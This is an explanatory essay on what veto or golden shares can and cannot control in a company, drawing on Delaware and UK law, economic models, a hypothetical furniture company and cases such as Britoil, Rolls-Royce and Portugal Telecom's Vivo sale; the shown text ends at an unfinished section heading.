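# What a veto share can and cannot control inside a company

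## What a veto share is and where its power comes from

A veto share lets its holder block certain acts of a company, regardless of how much of the capital the share represents. Those acts are listed in the company's charter, the founding document known as a certificate of incorporation in the United States and articles of association in the United Kingdom. Each item on the list is a consent right, meaning that the company needs the holder's agreement to do it. Governments are the best-known holders, and a veto share held by a government is usually called a golden share.

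The device spread in the 1980s, when the British government sold state companies to private investors and kept golden shares in some of them. It came back into politics in 2025, when the US government took a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese firm buy the steelmaker. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* (2026), this was the first golden share the US government had held.

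Most golden shares let their holder refuse changes of ownership, such as a purchase of the company or the sale of a major subsidiary. But much of the public concern about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is about how they train a model, when and to whom they release it, and whether they hand over its weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Whether a right to refuse ownership changes can govern these decisions depends first on ordinary company law.

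### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders own a company's shares, but other people run the company. In Delaware, the US state where many large American companies incorporate, section 141(a) of the state's company statute (Delaware Code, *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*) puts a board of directors in charge of the business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Officers, chosen as the board or the bylaws prescribe, manage it day to day. Open Casebook, a collection of law-school texts, also states that shareholders do not run the business, though people like to think they do.

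Shareholders vote on a short list of matters. They elect the directors, and a majority of them can ordinarily remove a director with or without cause. They vote on mergers, under *Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion* of the same law, and on most changes to the charter, under *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*. Under *Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, they also vote on selling all or substantially all of the company's assets and on dissolving the company. Unless the charter requires it, they don't vote on pledging the assets as security for a loan or selling them to a wholly owned subsidiary. The state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes the same arrangement, in which some major transactions need shareholder consent and business decisions generally belong to the board.

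Even on the listed matters, shareholders mostly vote on proposals the board has already made. A merger or a charter amendment begins with a board resolution, and a board can drop an asset sale after the shareholders have approved it. So apart from elections, ordinary shareholders have little more than a power to refuse, and they can use it only by assembling enough votes. A veto share gives one holder that kind of power.

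UK law starts from the same rule but gives shareholders more power. *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* contain a default charter for private companies. Article 3 makes the directors responsible for managing the business, but article 4 lets the shareholders pass a special resolution directing them to take a specified action or refrain from it. Such a resolution needs at least 75% of the votes, according to Elemental CoSec's *Model articles*, and it does not invalidate anything the directors did beforehand. The model articles for public companies repeat both rules.

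### How a charter attaches a veto to one share

Delaware's *Subchapter V. Stock and Dividends* lets a company issue a class of stock with full, limited or no votes, and with whatever "special rights" the charter sets out. *Subchapter I. Formation* allows the charter to limit the directors' powers and to require the vote of a particular class "for any corporate action". To give a founder or a government a veto share, the charter creates a class consisting of one share and requires that class's vote for certain acts. The holder of the share can then block any of those acts by voting no. In the UK, the model articles allow a similar result by letting a company issue shares with whatever rights its shareholders decide by ordinary resolution.

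The phrase "any corporate action" covers more than mergers and the rest of the short list, so a charter could in principle require the holder's consent to build a new factory or appoint a chief executive. The practical limits are that the provision must not contradict Delaware law, that someone must foresee the act and describe it, and that the act must come up for decision at an identifiable moment.

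Delaware also allows a charter to make a right depend on outside facts, including a decision by some other body. A veto could therefore take effect only when, say, a regulator declares an emergency. If the charter already authorizes the board to set the terms of new classes of stock, the board can create the veto share by resolution, without a new shareholder vote.

What a veto covers depends largely on how the clause is worded. The charter of a company named Stream required a majority of its Class B shareholders to approve any disposal of all or substantially all of its "assets or intellectual property". Stream argued that an agreement to transfer its pledged assets was invalid without that vote. Its opponent, SeeCubic, replied that the clause did not cover this kind of deal with secured creditors, according to the Delaware Courts document on the appeal. Under the statute, if a clause first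 took effect on or after August 1, 2023, a general requirement of shareholder consent to asset sales does not cover certain transfers of collateral to creditors unless the clause expressly includes them. A holder with a veto over "any sale of the company's assets" could therefore be unable to block such a transfer.

The veto is also separate from a share's dividend and its ordinary vote. The charter sets the dividend terms for each special class, which can be generous or provide no dividend at all. The Delaware Code gives each share one vote by default, but a charter can change that number. A veto share can therefore earn nothing, play no part in electing directors and still stop a merger. The U.S. Steel share, for example, pays no dividend and required no investment, according to the Atlantic Council.

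### A merger that wins 99% of the votes and fails

Alder Furniture is a made-up Delaware company with 1,000,000 ordinary shares, which carry one vote each, and one veto share, which has no ordinary vote. Its charter forbids any merger without the consent of the veto share's holder. The board agrees to merge with a larger competitor.

The board first adopts a resolution that approves the merger agreement and declares it advisable. At least 20 days before the stockholder meeting, the company sends notice with the agreement or a summary of it. The notice goes to holders of both voting and nonvoting stock, so the veto holder receives it too. At the meeting, holders of 990,000 ordinary shares vote in favor and holders of 10,000 vote against. The statute requires a majority of the outstanding voting shares, which here is 500,001, so the vote meets this requirement.

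The class that contains the veto share votes separately, though. That class has only one share, and its holder votes no, so the merger fails. Winning over the holders of the last 10,000 ordinary shares would not change the result, because the charter requires a majority in each class.

Blocking the same merger with ordinary votes would take 500,000 shares, enough to keep the other side from a majority. At an assumed price of $50 a share, those shares would be worth $25 million. The veto share gives its holder the same power to block this one kind of decision, and it may have cost the holder nothing.

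The holders of the 99% cannot delete the veto from Alder's charter unless the holder of the veto share agrees. Under Delaware's amendment rules, a class votes separately on any amendment that would change its special rights for the worse. Also, if a charter clause requires a larger vote than the statute does, only that same larger vote can repeal it.

The protection is strong, but the drafter must account for mergers. A merger agreement can rewrite the surviving company's charter, so a veto over amendments alone might not block a charter change made through a merger. Some mergers also need no vote of a company's shareholders unless its charter requires one. One example is a merger that leaves the surviving company's charter and existing shares unchanged and adds no more than 20% to its common stock. Alder's clause avoids both problems because it covers any merger, whether or not the statute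 requires a vote.

### Refusing, ordering, appointing and inspecting

Suppose that Alder's charter also requires the veto holder's consent before the company sells its old sawmill. If the board proposes a sale and the holder refuses, Alder keeps the sawmill. The holder may have hoped for new saws, a better manager and a full order book, but refusing the sale doesn't provide them. If the sawmill was losing money before the refusal, it will go on losing money afterwards.

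To make Alder buy new saws, the holder would need the power to give the board orders. Article 4 gives UK shareholders this power if they can gather 75% of the votes. In Delaware, a charter can go further and transfer some of the board's powers to another person, along with the duties attached to them. A government that took over Alder's investment decisions this way would be partly managing a furniture company, which is a different role from guarding against its sale.

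A power to appoint directors gives its holder influence through the people it chooses. Delaware law lets a company's charter give one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and give those directors more votes than the others on the board. Usually, only that class can remove them without cause. An appointed director takes part in decisions that would never come before a shareholders' meeting. But the director may be outvoted every time and owes duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders, so the holder cannot treat the seat as a second veto.

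A power to inspect is a right to see records, or to visit premises and question staff, without waiting for the company to propose anything. The merger at Alder came with a notice because the statute requires one, as it does for charter amendments, large asset sales and dissolutions. No such rule requires the company to tell shareholders that the sawmill has stopped replacing worn blades, so a holder with only a veto will probably hear about that late, if at all.

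A charter can grant any of these powers alongside a veto, and some real arrangements combine them. But each needs its own clause.

### A plain equity stake

Governments also buy ordinary shares, and news reports often mention these purchases alongside golden shares. On August 22, 2025, President Trump announced that the US government had taken a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. By February 2026 the government held direct stakes in 12 private firms and was in most cases the largest shareholder, according to Lincicome's critical account, *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (2026). A speaker on Columbia Law School's *Beyond Unprecedented* (2026) said such stakes were no longer reserved for emergencies, and mentioned golden shares as a special type of right that the government was negotiating elsewhere.

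A 9.9% stake in Alder would be 99,000 shares. If Alder paid a dividend of $1 a share, the stake would bring in $99,000 and the veto share nothing. If the stake's owner opposed the merger and everybody else supported it, the merger would go through by 901,000 votes to 99,000. An equity stake gives its owner part of the profits and votes. The largest shareholder may well have influence beyond its votes, especially if it is a government, but it has no right to stop anything unless it holds enough shares or has negotiated a special term.

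The Intel deal also shows that a government can acquire shares in a company and lose control over its conduct in the same transaction. According to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, the Biden administration had awarded Intel nearly $8 billion to build factories in the United States under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 program of support for chip manufacturing. The government could claw the money back if a company didn't meet the terms of its grant. In the 2025 deal, the government paid out the planned money faster, released Intel from most of its grant obligations as far as the law allowed, and received the 9.9% stake in exchange. Lawfare writes that the government got equity "rather than the U.S. being guaranteed additional new fabrication plants", although Intel may have made unpublished commitments. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* is more critical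 and argues that the arrangement erodes the state's ability to direct economic development. Judging by the published terms, this criticism has some force, because the old grant conditions covered what Intel would build and a shareholding by itself does not.

### Events and conduct

A corporate event is a single act that happens on a definite date and requires a formal decision and a signed document. At Alder, examples would be selling the subsidiary that owns the sawmill or moving the company's legal home from Delaware to another country. A consent right works well for such acts because the company knows when to ask for consent and the holder knows what a refusal will stop.

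Continuous conduct is the stream of management decisions and practices that never comes up for one formal vote. Examples are how carefully Alder maintains its saws and how quickly its staff deal with complaints about broken chairs. Each consists of hundreds of small choices, made mostly by people well below board level. The UK model articles allow directors to delegate their powers to any person on any terms they think fit, and to let that person delegate further. They require a written record of every decision the directors take, kept for at least ten years, but have no matching rule for a foreman's decisions.

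An action's importance does not determine whether a shareholder can veto it. Poor maintenance that ends in a fire can do Alder more harm than a change of legal home, but only the change of legal home is a proposal that a shareholder can reject. A charter can narrow this gap a little by requiring consent for a step in the conduct that happens on a definite date. For example, Alder's charter could require consent before the company lengthens the official interval between safety inspections. The holder could then block a change to the written schedule, but the veto would not stop a busy crew from skipping inspections.

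## Five questions that show whether a veto can reach a decision

The holder of Alder Furniture's veto share can stop a merger but can't stop a busy crew from skipping inspections. For the many decisions in between, the wording of the clause is only part of the answer. Five questions help to judge how far a veto reaches:

1. Coverage: does the decision take a form that the clause names?
2. Notice: does the holder learn of it before it is done?
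3. Default: if the holder refuses, is the company left doing what the holder wants?
4. Other routes: can the company reach the same end by an act that the clause does not name?
5. Use: will the holder refuse, and will the refusal stand up?

A veto works best when the company has no other route to the same result and the answer to each of the other questions is yes. Much of the reasoning behind the questions comes from three works on firms and referendums, none of which is about golden shares.

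### Coverage

No contract can describe every decision that will come up. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, called the rights that a contract lists specific rights, and all the others residual rights. In their example, a publisher orders a number of copies from a printer, then wants another print run that the contract doesn't mention. The printer owns the press, so it decides whether to do the extra run.

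Grossman and Hart's model has two dates. At the first, the managers of two firms sign a contract and invest in working together. At the second, someone has to make production decisions, labeled *q*, that were too complicated to describe in advance. The contract can therefore settle only who will choose *q*, and Grossman and Hart assume that the owner of each asset will.

In a veto share, the listed acts are the holder's specific rights, and the residual rights stay with the company's management.

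A longer list helps up to a point. In 1987 Turner Broadcasting, an American television company, sold a special class of shares to investors from the cable business. According to Finley (2002), in *Corporate Governance Issues Related to Strategic Investments in Public Companies*, these investors could elect seven of the 15 directors, and a majority of the seven could block certain decisions. These included any single commitment of more than $2 million outside the budget, and the appointment of anyone except named people to certain offices. A spending threshold like this turns some everyday spending into separate decisions that need approval. But all eight items Finley lists are transactions, appointments or legal steps, and none is about how well the staff do their work.

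A charter could instead require the holder's consent for "any decision affecting safety". That would cover many decisions, but it would also make the holder a second manager. Grossman and Hart point out that a holder with such open-ended control can't credibly promise to use it rarely, which can weaken the incentives of the people running the business.

### Notice

A right to decide is of little use to someone who doesn't know what is going on. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over mergers and charter changes but often have limited control over their board.

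In the model, a principal has formal authority and an agent looks for projects. With a veto share, the principal would be the share's holder and the agent would be the company's management. The principal's favorite project would bring her a benefit *B*, and the agent's favorite would bring him *b*. If the agent's favorite goes ahead, the principal can expect only α*B*, where α, which is at most 1, measures how well his choice suits her. Likewise, the agent can expect β*b* from her favorite.

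The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by making more effort. If the principal is informed, she picks her favorite. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, because it gives her something and choosing blindly could be worse. Her expected utility is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

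where $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her effort.

Suppose that *B* is 100, α is 0.5 and *e* is 0.8, and that the principal has the formal authority to overrule the agent every time. If she is informed 10% of the time, she gets 10 from her own choices and 36 from the agent's, or 46 in total before the cost of effort, and the agent's favorite goes ahead in 72% of cases. If she is informed 90% of the time and *e* stays the same, she gets 94, and the agent's favorite goes ahead in only 8% of cases.

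How much effort does each side make? The principal investigates until her marginal cost equals $(1-\alpha e)B$, so she looks harder when more is at stake and when she trusts the agent less. The agent works until his marginal cost equals $(1-E)b$, so he puts less effort into finding projects if he expects her to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal with many agents to supervise, or with little time to decide, tends to approve more proposals without examining them.

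A veto holder has less power than this principal, who can also impose a project of her own. But the principal approves blindly only because she prefers the agent's project to no project. A veto holder who fears a serious loss can refuse until management produces the evidence. This works for a merger, which needs the holder's approval, but not when managers leave vacancies unfilled, because they can do that without asking.

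Management may also have good reason to withhold information. In the model, an agent under the principal's authority volunteers information to help her investigate only if β is greater than *e*. If β is 0.3 and *e* is 0.8, he does better by saying nothing. The information that management does provide may be selective. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) finds that when interests are likely to differ enough, a proposer gains by giving the veto player only part of the information. A notice written by the company is therefore weaker protection than a right to inspect its records.

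### Default

A holder who refuses a proposal gets some other outcome, which the holder may not like either. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied voters who can only accept or reject a budget that an official proposes. If they reject it, spending goes to a fall-back level fixed by law, which may be last year's budget or nothing. The worse the fall-back is for the voters, the more the official can get them to accept.

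The same logic applies to a single holder. Suppose Alder's charter requires the holder's consent before the company changes the area of forest it fells each year. The holder, a regional government, would like 60 hectares, and Alder wants as many as it can get. The holder accepts any proposal that is at least as close to 60 as the current area is. If *v* is the holder's ideal and *q* is now the current area, then whenever *q* is below *v*, the largest area the holder will accept is 2*v* − *q*.

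| Current area, which stays if the holder refuses | Area after Alder's best proposal |
|---|---|
| 20 hectares | 100 hectares |
| 40 hectares | 80 hectares |
| 50 hectares | 70 hectares |
| 60 hectares | 60 hectares |
| 70 hectares | 70 hectares |

If the starting point is 20 hectares, the holder accepts 100, because 40 hectares too many is no worse for the holder than 40 too few. Alder gets the whole benefit of the change. If the starting point is 70 hectares, the holder can refuse any increase, but Alder will never propose the cut to 60 that the holder wants. Many worries about a company's conduct are like the second case, because the company is already doing what the holder dislikes.

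Romer and Rosenthal illustrate their argument with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get voters to approve, even if they would all prefer a cheaper one. The paper also describes school budgets in Oregon, where the legal fall-back depended on what each district had spent in 1916. Their model predicts higher spending in districts with a low fall-back, but they had not yet tested this.

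The proposer's advantage depends partly on knowing what the other side will accept. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who doesn't know what the veto player would reject. That proposer may do best by offering a menu of options, and the veto player often gets her first choice. So the holder of a veto share may gain by keeping its limits private, as long as the company has a reason to make an offer.

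### Other routes

If a veto clause covers only one way of doing something, management can look for another. Under a threshold such as Turner Broadcasting's $2 million for any one item, a company that wants to spend $6 million might arrange four contracts of $1.5 million each. It could also put the spending in the annual budget, since the threshold applied only to commitments outside the budget. A careful drafter can require related contracts to be added together, but then someone has to decide which contracts are related.

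A second route can weaken the veto even if it is somewhat worse than the first. Suppose Alder expects to gain $25 million from merging with its competitor. If the holder refuses, Alder could license its designs to the competitor and sign a long supply contract, for a gain of $22 million. The refusal costs Alder $3 million, and the competitor still gets much of what the holder wanted to keep from it. If the license and contract gained Alder only $2 million, refusing the merger would have much more effect.

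### Use

A holder may have the right to refuse but not use it. A holder who refuses a sale may be blamed if the company later closes a factory, and other shareholders may challenge the refusal in court. A clause can also restrict the reasons for a refusal. When an affiliate of British Telecommunications invested about $1.5 billion in McCaw, an American mobile phone company, it received consent rights over matters including share issues and major asset sales. Finley notes that the affiliate could not unreasonably withhold most of these consents. The agreement treated a refusal as unreasonable, with some exceptions, if it was based on anything other than a good-faith judgment of McCaw's best interests.

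Some holders save their refusals for important matters. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling subordinates only when a decision would do real damage, which encourages them to show initiative on everything else. She keeps her authority but gives up much of the day-to-day control it could provide.

It's hard to tell this restraint from weakness by counting a holder's refusals. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its safety committee can stop a product's release. One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A lack of refusals is a reason for doubt but not proof, because subordinates who expect a refusal may never make the proposal, as Aghion and Tirole point out. A holder with real power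 could then have the same record as a weak one.

### Two decisions at Alder

Suppose Alder's board is considering selling the whole company. Separately, its managers are gradually cutting safety staff, mostly by not replacing people who leave. The probabilities in the table are invented. Each is the chance that a question has the answer the holder needs, given that every question above it does too.

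| Question | Sale of the company | Gradual cut in safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Notice | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Default | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| No other route | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Use | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| All five together | 0.63 | 0.006 |

Multiplying the numbers in each column gives the holder a 63% chance of using its veto to get what it wants on the sale, and about a 0.6% chance on the staff cut. The default is uncertain for the staff cut because forbidding further reductions doesn't fill posts that are already empty.

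Low coverage is the main reason the veto is unlikely to stop the staff cut. Using the sale's figures for the other four questions would raise the result only to 3.2%, and even setting all four to 1 couldn't raise it above 5%. Raising coverage alone to 0.98 would bring the result to about 12%. Alder's charter could do this by requiring consent before the safety team falls below 40 people.

Getting timely notice would then become the biggest obstacle. If Alder also had to report its safety staffing every month, and this raised the chance of timely notice to 95%, the result would be about 23%. Most of the remaining trouble would come from the holder's reluctance to refuse and from other ways around the veto. For instance, Alder could keep 40 people on the safety team but give half of them other work.

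### Trading consent for better conduct

This calculation leaves out bargaining, which is a strong argument for veto shares. A holder who can block something the company badly wants can trade its consent for better conduct, including conduct that no clause mentions. Grossman and Hart's model allows for such a trade, because the owner of an asset may sell the right to make a decision. Sometimes a threat to refuse may be enough, as seems to have happened over U.S. Steel's Granite City plant in 2025.

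The British government made a trade of this kind in 1988. It held a golden share in Britoil, a Scottish oil company it had privatized, when BP, a larger company, set out to buy Britoil. In January the government's position was that it intended to use the share, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. BP kept buying until it owned about 80% of Britoil's ordinary shares. On February 23, the finance minister, Nigel Lawson, told Parliament that the government would not use its share as long as BP kept a set of promises, which he summarized (Hansard, 1988).

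The promises were mostly about how BP would run the business. BP planned to spend £300 million to £325 million a year on North Sea exploration by 1990, compared with about £200 million spent by the two companies in 1988. It promised that the takeover would not reduce the number of staff in Aberdeen and Glasgow. It also agreed to choose Britoil's chairman and most of its nonexecutive directors jointly with the government. Lawson kept the share in reserve and said the government could use it to replace Britoil's entire board if BP broke its promises, which a veto alone would not have allowed.

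In July 1990 the government announced that it would give up the share and that BP had kept its promises. According to the minister's statement in Hansard (1990), estimated reserves in Britoil's producing fields had grown by 24.5%, compared with the 5% promised, and BP was confident of spending £310 million on drilling that year. McGregor reported in *The Herald* that a parliamentary committee had been less satisfied, believing that BP had kept the letter of its promise on jobs but perhaps not fully the spirit. BP had announced 970 redundancies in the two cities, although total employment there remained higher than before the takeover. It had also sold $610 million of Britoil's assets, which the government accepted as ordinary trading for a company of BP's size.

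Britoil shows that a holder can get promises about conduct in return for consent. How much those promises changed BP's conduct is less clear. In 1988 an opposition MP said that the promised exploration budget was lower than what the two companies had spent in 1985. Lawson replied that oil prices had collapsed in 1986. That is a fair point, but a recovery in the oil market might also have led BP to spend more without any promise. The minister said that once the government gave up the share, BP could operate in the North Sea like any other international oil company.

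Whether such a promise lasts depends on how soon the company will need consent again. Suppose Alder needs the holder's consent to issue bonds, and each issue is worth $6 million to the company. In return for consent, Alder promises to keep extra safety staff at a cost of $2 million a year. If it breaks the promise, there is a 50% chance that the holder finds out and refuses the next bond issue, so the expected loss is $3 million. If Alder needs consent every year, breaking the promise saves only $2 million before the next request, so it does better to keep the promise. If it needs consent every ten years, it can save $20 million before the next request and will probably break the promise.

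More generally, let *k* be the yearly cost of the promise, *T* the number of years between requests, *p* the chance that the holder detects a breach and refuses, and *w* the value of the next consent. Ignoring interest and reputation, the company has a reason to keep its promise if

$$kT < pw.$$

If the chance of detection and refusal falls to 20%, the expected loss is only $1.2 million, so even yearly requests aren't enough. The holder still needs a way to find out what the safety staff are doing.

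Frequent requests for consent can also improve the terms a veto holder gets. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) explains that a veto holder who expects further proposals has a reason to reject an acceptable one in the hope of a better one. By analogy with haggling between buyers and sellers, this could force the proposer to keep moderating its offers. A company that needs consent only once can more easily make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

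High costs of delay can help the holder too. If each week of delay costs Alder $500,000, a holder who takes eight weeks to answer costs it $4 million without refusing anything. But the delay may also hurt the holder. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who loses money while she investigates is more likely to approve an urgent proposal without examining it properly. A government waiting for the jobs that Alder's bond issue would fund is in the same position.

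The trade doesn't work if Alder has a cheap alternative to the bond issue, or knows that the holder wants the bond issue just as much as it does. A clause like McCaw's could also rule out the trade, because a holder who refused a bond issue to get more safety staff would have to argue that the refusal itself was in the company's best interests.

If the company needs consent only once, the veto holder can ask for lasting rights as well as promises. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, had the power to object to OpenAI's restructuring, although she held no share in the company. One condition of her statement of no objection was that the nonprofit would keep the sole power to appoint and remove the new for-profit company's directors (Delaware News, 2025). OpenAI also agreed to give her advance notice of major governance changes, according to Mondaq. California's attorney general,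 Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that he had also obtained concessions and would not oppose the plan in court. The appointment power and the duty to give notice continue after the restructuring, even if OpenAI never needs consent again.

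## What veto shares have covered and what they have blocked

Alder's veto works much better against a merger than against a gradual cut in safety staff. If real veto shares follow the same pattern, their terms should mostly list corporate events, and their holders should mostly have used them to stop transactions. This section makes a first test of that prediction on six arrangements, five of which involve governments.

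### Six arrangements and the acts they list

The British government holds one £1 special share in BAE Systems, which builds warships and combat aircraft, and one in Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines and the reactors for British submarines. BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) and Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022) set out the terms. Rolls-Royce's *Voting Rights and Capital* (2026) lists the special share alongside about 8.4 billion ordinary shares in issue at the end of 2025. The British government also holds special shares in Royal Mail, the postal company, and OneWeb, a satellite internet company. The Portuguese state held 500 special shares in Portugal Telecom until 2011.

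The sixth arrangement is private and comes from steward ownership, a movement that tries to keep companies independent and committed to a purpose. Thomas (2022), in *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, uses the charters of two companies to describe the American version: Ziel, which makes clothing on demand, and Creative Action Network, which sells artists' designs. In both, a foundation holds the veto share.

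| Company | Ownership | Seat and nationality | Disposal of assets | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | No foreign holder above 15% of the votes | Citizenship rules for directors | None | None |
| Rolls-Royce | Limit on foreign holders; voluntary winding up | Citizenship rules for chairman, chief executive and board | 25% or more of the submarine nuclear business or of the group | Security committee if the chief executive is not British |
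| Royal Mail | Major changes of ownership | Head office and tax residence | None announced | None announced |
| OneWeb | Sale of the company | Head office | None announced | Other countries' access to its technology |
| Portugal Telecom | Competitors' stakes above 10%; new shares | Head office | Principles for buying and selling stakes | The company's general aims |
| Ziel and Creative Action Network | Sale or liquidation; votes for outsiders | None | Sale of the company's assets | None, apart from the public benefit named in the charter |

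All six veto shares cover changes of ownership. Three also have an entry under operations that contains more than the charter's wording, but none of those entries concerns how well the company does its work.

### BAE Systems and a rule that enforces itself

The BAE share gives the government a veto only over changes to certain of the company's articles, which need its written consent under article 11. The most important of these is article 33, which stops any one foreign person from having an interest in more than 15% of the votes. The share doesn't give the government a general right to refuse a takeover.

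Suppose a foreign fund builds up a stake of 18%. Once BAE's directors believe this has happened, they must send the fund a notice giving it at least 21 days to sell enough shares to get back to the limit. The shares covered by the notice lose their votes immediately. If the fund ignores the notice, the directors have the company sell the shares at the best price it can reasonably get, and the fund receives the proceeds without interest. Buying through a London subsidiary wouldn't help, because a British company also counts as foreign if foreigners control more than 30% of its votes or make up a third of its board.

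The prohibition applies by default, and the directors can relax it only with the government's approval, so the government doesn't have to do anything to keep it in force. The holder of an ordinary consent right, by contrast, must be willing to refuse each time. The government can end the whole arrangement whenever it likes by having BAE redeem the special share for £1 or convert it into an ordinary share.

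A charter could protect a rule about conduct in the same way, but article 33 works because ownership is easy to measure. BAE keeps a register of foreign-held shares, and the 15% limit is a clear threshold. An article requiring BAE to maintain its shipyards to a high standard would be just as hard to delete, but the directors would be judging their own maintenance, and the special share would give the government no right to inspect the shipyards. The share entitles the government to receive notice of shareholders' meetings and attend them, but it may speak there only on business that affects the listed articles its share protects.

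Article 11 also doesn't stop a British buyer without foreign control from acquiring BAE, or BAE from selling its shipyards. The government could still act under other laws, such as the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block acquisitions on security grounds.

### How Rolls-Royce's articles close other routes

Rolls-Royce's special share covers asset sales. Under article 18, the board needs the government's prior written consent to dispose of a material part of the submarine nuclear business or of the group as a whole. A part is material if its net assets, or the price paid for it, reach 25% of the net assets of the business in question. It is also material if it earns 25% of that business's average profits over the last three financial periods.

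The clause covers several ways of avoiding this threshold. Connected sales count as one. If a subsidiary issues new shares to an outsider and Rolls-Royce loses control of it as a result, that counts as a disposal. If the subsidiary belongs to the nuclear business, its full value counts toward the 25%, even if Rolls-Royce keeps a large minority stake. The government can ask the auditors to settle the valuation, and their decision is final.

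Rolls-Royce could still sell 24% of the nuclear business to one buyer, 24% of the remainder to another a few years later, and 24% of what was left to a third, which would leave it with about 44% of the original business. None of these sales would need consent if they were unconnected and each part also stayed below the profit threshold. The government buys the reactors, so it would probably notice the first sale and raise the matter in some other way.

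When Rolls-Royce wants to amend the definitions in its articles, it must notify the government, which then has 20 business days to object that the change harms its rights. If the government doesn't answer in time, the company may make the change.

This careful drafting would make it hard to sell the reactor business without the government's consent, but it doesn't help if a reactor arrives late or costs too much.

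### A foundation that must refuse

Steward ownership splits shareholders' rights three ways. Managers and other insiders hold the voting shares. Outside investors hold shares that can earn dividends but carry no ordinary votes, although these investors may have consent rights over exceptional transactions. The foundation holds the veto share, which lets it block a sale or liquidation, a change to the company's stated public benefit, or any attempt to give outsiders votes.

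The charters are meant to keep the foundation's judgment independent. It can't have economic beneficiaries, and the people who decide for it may not profit from what it does. Thomas reports that the charter of the Purpose Foundation, a Swiss body that acts as holder, also obliges it to veto an attempted sale. This commits the foundation in advance, whereas a minister can weigh a refusal against jobs, diplomacy or the next election.

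Requiring a foundation to refuse every sale makes refusal more certain, but it rules out a trade like the one over Britoil, because the foundation can't offer its consent in exchange for better treatment of workers or suppliers.

Such a veto could miss changes like those at Etsy, an online marketplace founded for handmade goods. Thomas cites Etsy as a company that some observers think lost its social mission. It went public in 2015. Two years later, after investors complained about poor sales growth, the board dismissed the chief executive and hired a former eBay executive. Etsy replaced its long mission statement with a short phrase, disbanded the team responsible for the mission and eventually let its certification as a socially responsible business lapse. Users complained about mass-produced goods on the site.

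Etsy had no veto share. If a foundation had held one on the terms used by Ziel, it could have blocked a new mission statement only if the old one had been the public benefit written into the charter. It couldn't have blocked the chief executive's dismissal, the closure of the team or the sale of mass-produced goods. The model's use of non-voting shares for investors might have helped more, because investors without votes have less power to push a board into replacing the chief executive.

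Thomas makes a similar criticism of the model itself, which protects managers from investors but doesn't require the managers to put the mission first. The article proposes adding measures of social impact to the charter, so that investors would gain power to correct the company if it strayed. Such measures would need reliable reporting. A Delaware public benefit corporation, the legal form the model builds on, must report on its mission to stockholders at least every two years. But a study that Thomas cites found that only 8% of benefit corporations had produced the report the law required.

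The evidence from this model is limited. When Thomas wrote, only Ziel and Creative Action Network used it in the United States, and no court had tested it as a whole.

### Portugal refuses the sale of Vivo

In 2010 Vivo was Brazil's largest mobile phone operator. Portugal Telecom and Telefónica, a larger Spanish company, controlled it through a holding company they owned equally. In May, Telefónica offered €5.7 billion for Portugal Telecom's half. Portugal Telecom's board rejected the offer. Telefónica raised it to €6.5 billion, and then to €7.15 billion on the eve of the June 30 shareholders' meeting.

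About 74% of the votes cast at the meeting favored the sale. The Portuguese government voted its 500 special shares against it, and the chairman of the meeting declared the proposal defeated. Prime Minister José Sócrates defended the veto by pointing to Brazil's strategic importance for the company.

On July 8, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Commission v Portugal* (C-171/08) that the state's special rights in Portugal Telecom broke the rules on free movement of capital. The European Commission had referred the case in January 2008, before anyone bid for Vivo. The judgment didn't cancel the June 30 vote, but it left the government little justification for continuing to block the sale. On July 28, Portugal Telecom agreed to sell its half for €7.5 billion and announced that it would buy about 22% of Oi, another Brazilian telephone company. Portugal gave up its special rights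 the following year.

On the first four of the five questions, the government was in a fairly good position:

- Coverage was arguable but sufficient on the day. The nearest item in the articles concerned the principles for buying and selling stakes in other companies, and the chairman of the meeting treated the state's votes as decisive.
- Notice was easy, because the offer had been public for about seven weeks.
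- The default suited the government's stated aim, since Portugal Telecom stayed in Brazil. It did leave the company sharing control of Vivo with a partner that wanted to buy it out.
- Portugal Telecom had no obvious other route to the same sale while the veto stood. The July agreement went through because the government didn't block it a second time.

The weak point was use. The government was willing to refuse, but its legal right to do so didn't stand up.

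After the veto, Telefónica paid €350 million, or 4.9%, more than the price the government had blocked. It had already raised its offer by €1.45 billion, or 25%, through ordinary bargaining before the veto, and it might have paid a little more anyway to end the dispute. Buying the stake in Oi kept Portugal Telecom in Brazil, which may have mattered more to the government than the price. The company might have reinvested there without a veto, though the government's open insistence on Brazil must have made it harder to leave.

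### What EU law demands

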